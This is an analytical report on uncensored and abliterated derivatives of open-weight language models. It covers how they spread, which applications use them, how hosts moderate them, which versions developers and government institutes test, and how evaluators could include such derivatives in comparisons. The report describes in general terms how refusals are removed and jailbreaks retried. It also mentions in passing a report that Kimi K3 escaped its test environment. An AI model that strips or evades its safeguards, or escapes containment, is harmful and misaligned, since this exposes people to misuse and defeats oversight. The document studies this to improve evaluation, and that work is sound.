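Copies also appear on other sites. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five smaller platforms and found 3,826 (33%) on at least one. They searched for the same publisher and model name, so they would have missed any copy under a new name. Some of these platforms import models from the main host in bulk, so a derivative can spread without anyone choosing to copy it.

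The number of compressed copies is not a measure of how much people prefer them. Among the repositories whose format Sokhansanj could identify, 47.5% held compressed models, but these received only 10.1% of tracked downloads. The download share may be far too low, because it would amount to about 4 million downloads, while the account with the most repositories in the same study had 9.2 million by itself. 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest publisher of compressed copies. Sokhansanj inferred compression from tags and names and warns that the results are only indicative.

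NPR reports that the developer of the automatic abliteration tool is working to keep the tool available in case hosting sites take down altered models. As long as the original release remains online, someone can replace a deleted derivative by making a new one.

### What people build with derivatives

Models run on personal computers leave no record of what users ask them, so researchers study public software instead. 10a Labs searched a large code-sharing site and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing programs.

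10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category covers software for hacking, committing fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the absence of safeguards. 10a Labs classed the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals reviewed by hand the 229 applications the team found on the same site in 2025. The reviewers judged most of them benign and 14, or about 6%, malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Part of the gap may reflect a real change, since 10a Labs's search was larger and more recent. But the two studies also used different definitions, and cybersecurity software is especially hard to classify because criminals and companies testing their own defenses can use the same tool to break into a network.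 No human checked 10a Labs's classifications, so the 25% is best treated as a rough estimate.

Neither figure measures harm. A malicious application that nobody runs counts the same as a popular one. Many of the 1,643 applications are probably small personal projects, since on average only about seven users of the code-sharing site had marked each one as interesting.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began months before automation sped up the production of derivatives, so it did not simply follow the number of derivatives. 10a Labs links the increase to a separate catalog from which people can install a compressed model with one command. That catalog appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from the main host appear in 14%. One family of derivatives is used in 30% of all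 the applications, mainly because the catalog includes it by default. The timing fits 10a Labs's explanation but doesn't prove it. People's use of the catalog is another reason the main host's download counts may be a poor measure of use.

These studies offer little evidence of demand for help with biological or chemical weapons. Lin and colleagues sorted the advertised functions of their models into ten types, and none concerns such weapons. The largest specific type was sexual role-play, with 3,446 models, while 413 were advertised for offensive cybersecurity. They also found 32 advertisements for or discussions of uncensored models on three criminal forums, mostly about sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking.

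The lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody uses derivatives to plan attacks, because someone planning an attack would have no reason to publish software or advertise the plan. Evidence of terrorist use is anecdotal. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

### How hosts moderate derivatives

Lin and colleagues report that the main host had flagged 1,916 models, 16.52% of their census, as violating its content policy. The flag is a tag that reads "not for all audiences". According to the host's explanation, visitors to a tagged page see a warning and can click through to the files, and they can turn the warnings off in their settings. The percentage therefore shows how many models carried a warning, not how many the host removed. It may not measure violations either, since the guidance shows users where to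 add the tag, and some publishers probably applied it themselves.

The host last updated its content policy on May 11, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy prohibits content designed to damage computer systems, gain unauthorized access to them or generate malicious code. Uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their content to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The host can delete content or suspend accounts, and it reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops.

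These provisions concern harmful purposes and outputs, and an abliterated model does not clearly fall under them. Its publisher may describe it as a general assistant or a research tool, although it will also write malware on request. A model advertised for attacks falls under them more clearly. Stokel-Walker reports that the host removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but many other models without safeguards remained.

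The duty to reduce misuse could apply to derivatives more broadly, because removing a model's refusals makes it easier to misuse for the purposes the policy names. The number of abliterated models still openly listed suggests that the host does not interpret the duty that way or does not enforce it widely. At the time of Lin and colleagues' study, moderators acted on user reports and did not search for altered models themselves, so an unreported derivative could stay online indefinitely.

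## Which versions do developers, governments and independent testers test now?

Most developers and government institutes test the original release, with its refusals in place. OpenAI is the clearest exception among developers, because it tested an altered copy of gpt-oss before releasing the model and reported the results. Academics, nonprofits and small companies run most tests of altered copies.

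### What open-weight developers disclose

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI reviewed what three large open-weight developers had published about their safety testing. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a short evaluation showing low compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models. As far as the reviewers knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove a model's safeguards before testing it.

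Any of the three companies could have altered a model in-house without saying so publicly. But outsiders who compare releases have only the published results, which were for models with their safeguards intact.

Other developers besides these three companies did the same. A month later, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI cited the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of developers estimating harm from how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. They said a key flaw of such tests is that they cover only the released version, when a determined attacker can fine-tune the model before using it.

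Disclosures since then vary widely. According to CAISI, by July 2026 Z.ai had published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but nothing on its safeguards, cyber capabilities or resistance to hijacking. Yet Z.ai helped write the 2026 framework, described earlier, under which developers should consider the whole range of variants an open release may produce. Reflection AI disclosed much more in November 2026, including refusal rates on high-risk biological requests for its own model and for gpt-oss, but those rates are also for models that still had their safeguards.

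### OpenAI altered its own model but not its rivals

Wallace and colleagues made the altered versions of gpt-oss-120b described earlier from a near-final version of the model, which they say was about as capable as the one OpenAI released.

The researchers tested the rival open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as their developers had published them, without extra training or the same tools. To estimate what web browsing might add, they also tested a commercial research product that apparently ran on R1. They tested OpenAI's closed model o3 in a helpful-only version, prepared so that refusals do not hide capability.

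Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the rivals' worst case. The main reason was probably that the rivals had not received the biology training and, apart from R1, were not tested with browsing. Refusals probably mattered less, because most of the biology tests asked harmless questions that models seldom refuse, and on the test about biological threats the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers from rivals that refused.

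OpenAI concluded that its release would add only a little to what open models already offered. This conclusion is cautious, because the unequal treatment probably made the addition look larger than it was. Suppose the altered gpt-oss scores 50 on some test and an unaltered rival scores 45. The release then seems to add 5 points, but if the same alterations would have raised the rival to 52, gpt-oss adds nothing.

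The same figures would mislead anyone who used them to rank the releases by risk. In the example, the rival looks safer by 5 points but would be more capable after alteration. The comparison also can't show how dangerous open models have become as a group. If each developer checks only that its release adds little to the risk from previous ones, many small additions can add up to a large increase that no single test reveals.

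Tech Against Terrorism wrote in 2026 that it knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had tried to remove its safeguards and published the result. If that statement covers any such test, OpenAI's paper contradicts it, because Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss, a major release, and published the results.

The nonprofit's statement is more accurate if read narrowly. The nonprofit was proposing tests of resistance to abliteration, whereas OpenAI removed refusals through further training. OpenAI also wanted to learn what the model could do without refusals, not how much effort it took to remove them, so its paper gives no measure of how long the safeguards held. Even if the statement is read broadly, OpenAI's test is a single clear exception, from August 2025.

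### What government institutes tested

CAISI ran a compressed version of the downloaded GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. It checked the setup by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published.

In its capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' provider filters to reduce refusals, but left the refusals learned in training active in all models, including the Chinese ones. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's cyber scores, since the model did not refuse the exploit-development tasks. The effect in biology is less clear, because CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, and none of its capability tests was specific to hazardous biology. Its results therefore can't show how capable an altered GLM-5.2 would be in that field.

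The next assessment came even closer to a release. Moonshot AI began serving Kimi K3 from its own platform on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber capability on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

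Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In a simulated attack on a corporate network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, so an abliterated copy would probably have scored about the same. But the assessment did not cover biology or chemistry. If Kimi K3 refuses many dangerous requests in those fields, an abliterated copy could behave very differently from the model the institutes tested.

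The institutes updated their page on August 12, after the weights became public, but the page still described the July tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had announced the institute would test Kimi K3 once the weights were available. Neither institute appears to have published a test of the downloaded weights or an altered copy since then.

In its July tests, UK AISI used the original releases of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When V4-Pro refused a cyber task, the testers tried again until it complied. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of either model and says its results probably understate their maximum capability slightly.

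Retrying a refused request works only when refusals are rare. A model that refuses a task 20% of the time will refuse five independent attempts in a row in about 0.03% of cases, while one that refuses 99% of the time will do so in about 95% of cases. Testers can therefore use repeated attempts instead of an altered copy on many cyber tasks, but not on biological requests that a model almost always refuses.

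### What independent testers tested

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit, tested Kimi K3 in two settings. The first was Moonshot's own service, with reasoning switched on and a filter on requests. The second used the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning switched off and no such filter. The second setting is closer to what someone who downloads the model will meet. But because the filter and the reasoning changed together, the audit can't show which of them caused any difference in the results. Neither setting used an altered copy of the model.

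Sokhansanj, Tech Against Terrorism, and Dombrowski and colleagues tested altered copies, but model size limits such testing. The FAR.AI toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one powerful server and does not support spreading the work over several, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest open models are therefore the hardest for outsiders to test, even though their altered copies would matter most.

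| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, original and altered; rivals as released | o3, helpful-only | Own model only |
| CAISI, capability | GLM-5.2, downloaded | Filters off, trained refusals active | None |
| CAISI, safeguards | GLM-5.2, downloaded | Filters on | None |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3, before the weights were public | Filters off | None |
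| Agarwal | Kimi K3, on two companies' servers | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 23 models, including derivatives | Four models | Two made by third parties |

### European and American rules

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories agree to test these models with techniques that match the abilities of the people likely to misuse them. They should also make sure the models' safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release each model.

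Testing only the original release of an open-weight model would hardly meet that standard, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. But the Code asks signatories to send their detailed results to the EU's AI Office and to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce risk. A developer could therefore run a thorough removal test without the public seeing the result.

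Under guidelines the European Commission published the same month, a person who significantly changes someone else's model becomes the legal provider of the modified version. As a rough test, the Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Under the Commission's 2025 criterion, someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Publishers of derivatives will almost never reach that level. If the original took 3 million hours on a given chip, the alteration would have to take more than 1 million, and abliteration requires no training and very little computing. The amount of computing is a reasonable guide to how much capability an alteration adds, but not to how much refusal it removes. Someone could therefore make a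 model comply with nearly every harmful request without taking on a provider's duties.

President Trump established a voluntary US review of AI models by executive order in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the order creates no licensing requirement. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold, and developers whose models meet it can give government agencies access for 30 days before release.

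The framework that officials presented to companies on August 4 left open-weight models out of the review. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the text defined a covered model as closed-source and disclaimed any restriction on open models after release. Officials also said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier capabilities.

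It is unclear whether that happened, because the framework is not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown.

Even an extension might do little to get altered copies tested. The review concerns cybersecurity, and Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the public release. For an open model, that would be the original with its safeguards in place. A voluntary American review also has little influence over Chinese developers, whose models account for about half of recent derivatives. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never suited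 to Kimi K3 or Qwen.

Tech Policy Press argued in August that the review should cover open-weight models, partly because Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, as some closed models had. That argument concerns models acting on their own. A separate argument for covering open-weight models is that other people can modify them after release.

### Should developers try to remove their own safeguards first?

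Tech Against Terrorism proposes that developers try to remove a frontier model's safeguards before publishing its weights, and then publish the results. If the attempt succeeds and the model is highly capable, the nonprofit suggests that the right response may be a controlled release or no release.

The best argument for testing before release is that nobody can recall weights after publication, so a later test can't change the decision to release them. Developers are also well placed to run the test because they have hardware that outside testers lack and know how they trained the model. Tech Against Terrorism believes that a competent team could settle the question for a frontier model in a few weeks, and notes that researchers have already removed refusals from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

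One objection is that publishing such tests teaches attackers to modify models in the same way. Wallace and colleagues considered this and decided that the value of openness outweighed the risk, since they described their method only in general terms and kept the altered weights private. The objection is weaker for simple refusal removal, because the methods are already public and anyone can download the modified models. It is stronger for the other half of OpenAI's test, in which experts used specialized data to make a model better at biology.

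A small developer can't match the computing budget of the attacker that OpenAI assumed. But removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than training it to be as dangerous as possible, so a rule could require every developer to test a version without refusals and only the largest developers to also test one trained to be as dangerous as possible.

A harder problem is that a developer could choose a test its model will pass. In Young's comparison of older and newer releases, the results depended partly on the method used to remove refusals. From the older model to the newer one, the change in how much refusal survived ranged from a drop of 1 percentage point to a gain of 37 with one method, and from a drop of 26 points to a gain of 34 with the other. A developer that reported only the more flattering method could make a fragile safeguard look durable. Results also depend on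 how refusals are counted, since searching for stock phrases gave refusal rates that differed from a judge's by an average of 7 points per model.

The result may also be predictable. If nearly every release loses most of its refusals, testers learn little about a particular release by finding that its safeguards were removed. OpenAI measured what the model could do afterward, which is more informative.

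The last step of the proposal, holding back a model that fails, is the most contentious. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reported in December that the Business Software Alliance says these models bring benefits across industries, including lower AI costs. UK AISI says users can run them privately, adapt them and rely on a version that no provider will withdraw. Tech Against Terrorism also considers open models valuable and says it does not oppose publishing weights. A developer could accept the test and its publication but reject any automatic rule about what happens next.

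As long as publication is voluntary, developers who disclose their test results are at a disadvantage. OpenAI published what gpt-oss could do without its refusals, while Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. A reader comparing the two companies' reports could easily think gpt-oss was the more dangerous release, only because OpenAI had tested it harder.

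## Does testing only the original release understate permissiveness?

A test of the original release understates how much harmful help people can get from it if the original refuses many requests and a working derivative is available. It understates nothing if the tester only wants to know how the developer's own version behaves. The case for testing derivatives as well has four premises:

1. The comparison should show what a person with harmful intent can obtain.
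2. That person can obtain a derivative.
3. The derivative complies with more harmful requests than the original.
4. The derivative is still capable enough for its help to matter.

If an available derivative complies more often than the original, the original's score understates what a malicious person can get. Whether this matters for safety depends on how capable the derivative is.

### What is the comparison for?

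For comparisons that don't concern determined attackers, the original release's score is the right one, and an altered copy's score would mislead. An agency that wants to know how carefully a developer trained its model should test the version the developer published, because other people made the derivatives. A school choosing a chatbot needs to know how that chatbot will answer its pupils. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.

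But people usually compare models on biological and chemical requests because they worry about misuse, and the highly motivated minority matters most to that risk. Tse and colleagues argue that testers must judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could extract from the weights. Under their framework, a developer should publish weights without restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for uncensored variants too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must cover malicious fine-tuning.

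The original release's score is incomplete even as a measure of the developer's conduct, because the developer also chose to publish the weights and could foresee that people would alter them. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of altered models, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that improve their results.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four approaches to evaluation that account for the particular risks of open-weight models. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one satisfied all four approaches and most satisfied none.

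### Can an attacker get a derivative and run it?

Testing only the original release nearly always understates how permissive a popular model of moderate size can be. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources close to those of the original developer. Publishing the weights gives all four groups access at once, so an attacker with no special skill can use a copy that someone else has altered.

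Altered copies of a model can become the usual choice for a harmful purpose. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This doesn't show that anyone planning a biological or chemical attack would also choose an altered model.

The largest models are harder to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even if each took only half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, about 18 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte data-center chip. An 8-billion-parameter model stored the same way needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups.

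Hosting can remove this barrier, because only the company running the model needs the hardware. Companies already sell online access to uncensored models, including an altered GLM-5.3. But a hosting company can keep records, filter requests and close accounts, and someone planning an attack may not want it to see their questions. A hosted derivative therefore offers less privacy than a copy on the attacker's own machine, even if both comply equally.

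Some large releases may have no public derivative. Where none exists, the original's score may accurately describe what an unskilled person can get today, although a single capable team could change that by releasing one. Removing derivatives from the main sites would also limit access somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones, who can look for copies elsewhere.

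### Does the derivative comply more and still work?

Some original releases refuse so few requests that an uncensored version could hardly comply with more. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, The Next Web reported, but it refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests. Testing only the original can therefore still understate permissiveness on some requests, even if the model refuses nothing in another set.

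Alteration can also damage a model, and enough damage would cancel the effect of greater compliance. Effective dangerous capability, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance, gives a rough idea of how much damage that would take. If the original model complies with 5% of requests and the altered version with 90%, compliance has risen 18-fold. Accuracy, corrected for guessing, would then have to fall to one-eighteenth of its original level for the two to be equally dangerous. Tests of abliterated models have not found a loss of scientific knowledge close to that size.

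Long tasks are more sensitive to damage because errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about 12% of the time. This threefold drop is still much smaller than the 18-fold rise in compliance.

The result is different if the original already complies with 60% of requests. If its derivative complies with 90%, losing a third of its accuracy is enough to cancel the increase. The objection that derivatives are damaged is therefore serious for permissive releases but weak for those that refuse nearly everything.

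An attacker can also avoid a damaged copy if a better one exists. This is easier for an expert than for a beginner, who may not recognize a wrong answer and can't rely on the publisher's description. Testing the best available derivative shows what a well-informed person can obtain, which may be more than a beginner would get from the first copy that turns up in a search.

### Default, average and worst-case permissiveness

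Altered versions of a release can have different compliance rates from the original, so the release's permissiveness can be measured in three ways. Default permissiveness is the compliance rate of the original. Average permissiveness is the mean rate across all versions, weighted by how much people use each one. Worst-case permissiveness is the highest rate among the working versions that people can obtain.

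These can be very far apart. Suppose an original has 38.4 million downloads, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did in 2025, and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its derivatives have 1 million downloads between them and comply with 90%. (The compliance rates and the derivatives' downloads are invented.) Using downloads as a stand-in for use gives:

average = (38.4 million × 5% + 1 million × 90%) / 39.4 million ≈ 7%

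| Measure | Compliance | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5% | The version the developer published |
| Average | About 7% | A copy picked at random from all downloads |
| Worst case | 90% | What someone who looks for a derivative can get |

The average is close to the default because derivatives account for only 2.5% of downloads. It can also change without any change in access to harmful help. If downloads of the original doubled, the average would fall to about 6%, although everyone could still download the derivatives.

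Weighting compliance rates by downloads is a poor way to estimate misuse because people with harmful aims may be much more likely to choose a derivative. Suppose one in 1,000 downloads of the original leads to harmful use, compared with one in 10 downloads of the derivatives. There would then be 38,400 harmful users of the original and 100,000 of the derivatives, and the average compliance rate they encounter would be about 66% rather than 7%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the true average could be almost anywhere between 5% and 90%.

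Worst-case scoring avoids this uncertainty, but an obscure copy with ten downloads can determine the result, even if few attackers would ever find it. If people can reduce refusals to a similar level in nearly every release, worst-case scores will also hardly differ between releases.

Whether to use the average or the worst case depends on the type of harm. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives accidents such as bad health advice as an example of a risk that probably grows with the number of users. An average is informative about such harms if the test covers them. But a single user could cause a mass-casualty attack, so the worst case is more relevant for biological and chemical weapons. The worst case measures what people can obtain but doesn't predict how many will use it.

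### Closed models are open to attack too

Comparing an altered open model with an untouched closed one may seem unfair, because people can attack closed models too. Sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, according to the update by Bengio and colleagues. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists several GPT-4.1 models from OpenAI and several Gemini models from Google. *Illusory Safety* reports that a fine-tuning attack powerful against OpenAI's GPT models also worked on other closed and open models.

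The measured difference in permissiveness between open and closed models can depend on which versions are compared. Suppose a closed model complies with 5% of requests as served and 50% under attack, while an open model complies with 5% in its original form and 90% as a derivative. Comparing the two unaltered models shows no difference, which misses the real gap of 40 percentage points when both are attacked. Comparing the derivative with the unattacked closed model gives a gap of 85 points, more than twice as large.

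Equal treatment should mean measuring what an attacker with the same time, money and skill can get from each model. The methods can differ because, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, outsiders can edit the weights of open models but not closed ones. Leaving out derivatives because closed models have no equivalent would hide one of the main differences between the two kinds of release.

Jailbreaking a closed model also usually takes more effort than using an uncensored derivative. If at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds half the time, each attempt has about a 7% chance of success, whereas a derivative with 90% compliance usually answers the first plain request. This comparison is rough because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives ten-attempt results for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material that a model processes, and jailbreaks for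 dangerous biology may succeed more or less often. The provider of a closed model can also notice repeated attempts and block the account. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) acknowledges that people can jailbreak closed models or fine-tune them through an API, but concludes that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

Wallace and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing their altered gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, which they treated as an upper bound on what attackers could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. This is a fair way to compare what the two models can do without refusals, but it overstates what people can get from o3, because nobody can download the helpful-only version, while anyone can alter gpt-oss.

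Open releases can also make other developers' closed models less secure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because they are monitored.

### What if an equally capable derivative already exists?

Even if a test of the original misses a lot of permissiveness, the release may add little danger. If people can already download a derivative that is as capable and compliant as any copy of the new model, and as easy to run, an attacker gains almost nothing from the new release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this reasoning into a framework for marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing technology already makes possible.

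*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add to what already exists. The steps are (1) specifying the threat, (2) examining the risk without open models, (3) examining existing defenses, (4) gathering evidence of the marginal risk, (5) considering how hard that risk would be to defend against, and (6) stating the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier work on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models.

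This reasoning mattered more to OpenAI for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. In most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without web browsing.

Marginal risk is different from permissiveness. A derivative that complies with 90% of requests is highly permissive even if ten others do the same. The marginal-risk argument also doesn't justify testing only originals. Showing that an equally capable derivative already exists requires testing derivatives of older releases, and showing that the new release adds no risk requires testing an altered copy of it too. Even equal scores don't quite show that it adds no risk, since a new derivative that runs on a laptop gives more people access than an equally capable one that needs a data center.

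The argument is weakest when each release is slightly more capable than the last. Suppose the best existing derivative scores 50 on a test of dangerous capability, and the derivatives of the next ten releases each score 3 points more than the one before. The last would score 80. If experts had set a fixed limit at 60, the fourth release would have crossed it, but a developer that looked only at the latest increase would have had no more reason to stop then than at the first release.

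Expressing the increase as a percentage makes the problem worse, because the same increase looks smaller as the total grows. Going from 50 to 53 is a rise of 6%, while going from 77 to 80 is a rise of about 4%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

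A model's marginal risk therefore depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. With the second baseline, which rises as riskier models are released, every model can look acceptable while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this danger a "boiling frog" dynamic. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that developers alone decide whether to release open models and have no shared standards, so no common rule prevents this.

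*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects using comparisons with earlier open releases to justify new ones, calling this a slippery slope. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can pass a marginal-risk test with any increase by splitting it into smaller steps, and that the increases add up when many developers do the same. If ten companies each add 1 percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by about 10 points, although the post concedes that overlapping risks would lower the real figure.

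Competition can also weaken safeguards directly. GovAI found that some companies' safety policies allow them to relax their protections if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. A competitor's model is hard to assess from outside, so a company may overestimate it and relax its protections even though that model had not already created the danger. One careless release could also lead several companies to lower their standards at once.

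Despite these problems, marginal risk is useful for deciding whether to release a single model. Blocking a model accomplishes little if people can already download an equivalent one. But this reasoning treats existing models as a fixed baseline, and each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative growth in capability justifies a different release threshold.

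## How could evaluators include derivatives in a comparison?

Evaluators can test a sample of published derivatives, have a qualified team prepare a helpful-only version of each release, or test only each model's knowledge and assume that an altered copy would answer everything. Sampling shows what people can download today. A helpful-only version shows what a skilled attacker could get from a release, even if nobody has published a derivative. Testing knowledge takes the least effort and is the easiest to repeat, but it doesn't account for refusals that would survive alteration.

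| Design | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample published derivatives | Moderate, because there are many copies to run and grade | High for what people download | Low unless the evaluator keeps the files |
| Prepare a helpful-only version | High, especially for the largest models | High for a skilled attacker | Good for the same team, low for outsiders |
| Report knowledge alone | Low | Low | High |

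Each design fills a gap that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. A safety test before release covers only the files being released. Nobody has to test the modified versions that other people make from them, which may differ more from the original with each round of changes.

The designs work best together. An evaluator could measure the knowledge of every release, prepare helpful-only versions of the most knowledgeable ones, and sample published derivatives to see whether people can already download something similar. Even this combination would miss part of real misuse, because it relies mainly on automated tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such tests as broad and reproducible but says they capture little of the back-and-forth between a person and a model.

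### Sampling published derivatives

An evaluator who picks derivatives by hand can make almost any release look better or worse. A fixed rule prevents this. The evaluator could select the same number of most-downloaded derivatives for every release, at the same ages, such as 30 and 180 days after the developer published the weights.

Choosing by downloads favors copies that people use, although the counts include repeat downloads and miss people who reach a model through an online service. The evaluator has to save the ranking on the chosen day. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* explains that the main host shows downloads only for the past month and for all time, so nobody can look up later which copies were popular on day 30. For later dates, the monthly figure is better because the all-time figure favors older copies.

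Before ranking derivatives by downloads, the evaluator must group compressed copies with the derivative they came from. About two-thirds of the entries in 10a Labs's census are compressed copies, so three entries could easily be one model in three file formats. Adding up the downloads for all the formats gives the derivative its proper rank and only one place in the sample.

Grouping will not always succeed. 10a Labs could not identify the original model behind 6.3% of its entries, most of which were repackaged models with their own names and no record of their origin. Including only one derivative per publisher would also help, since several by the same person may share the same method and mistakes.

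Fixed dates matter because a year-old release has had far more time than a week-old one to attract people who are good at removing refusals. If a release has no derivative on the chosen date, the evaluator should record "none found" rather than a compliance rate of zero. A later check may find one, and the time it took to appear is also useful information.

This design doesn't require anyone to alter a model, but it does require a lot of grading. A comparison of 13 releases, with three derivatives of each at two dates and 400 requests per derivative, would produce 31,200 replies, not counting those from the original models. The evaluator also has to keep copies of the derivatives, because publishers and hosts can delete them at any time.

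A sample chosen by downloads doesn't show the worst case. A derivative may be popular because it writes good fiction or fits on a cheap graphics card, while a less popular one refuses less.

### Why every release needs the same number of copies

The highest compliance rate in a sample tends to rise with the number of copies tested, even when the derivatives of every release are equally permissive. Suppose that the true compliance rates of a release's derivatives average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and follow a bell curve. On average, the highest rate in a random sample will be:

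highest rate ≈ 80% + c × 5 points

The multiplier c depends only on how many copies the tester samples. It is about 0.85 for three copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for 30, so the highest rate will be near 84% for three copies, 88% for ten and 90% for 30.

If a tester sampled three derivatives of one release and 30 of another, the second release would seem about 6 points more permissive only because its sample was larger. The effect would be largest for popular releases, because they have the most derivatives to find.

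The highest rate partly reflects a real risk. If 30 derivatives exist and one of them complies with 90% of requests, an attacker can download that one. But the highest rate tends to rise as more derivatives are tested, and the number tested usually depends on the tester's time and budget. A comparison should not rank releases by how long someone spent on each. The average avoids this bias because it stays near 80% whether the tester samples three derivatives or 30. Evaluators can report the average, the highest rate and the number of derivatives tested.

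The real effect may be larger than in this example. The 20 derivatives in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had a standard deviation of 11.4 points, though part of that came from differences between model families. With that spread, the highest of three copies would average about 90%. For 30 copies, the formula gives an impossible average of more than 100%, because the bell curve is a poor approximation near that limit.

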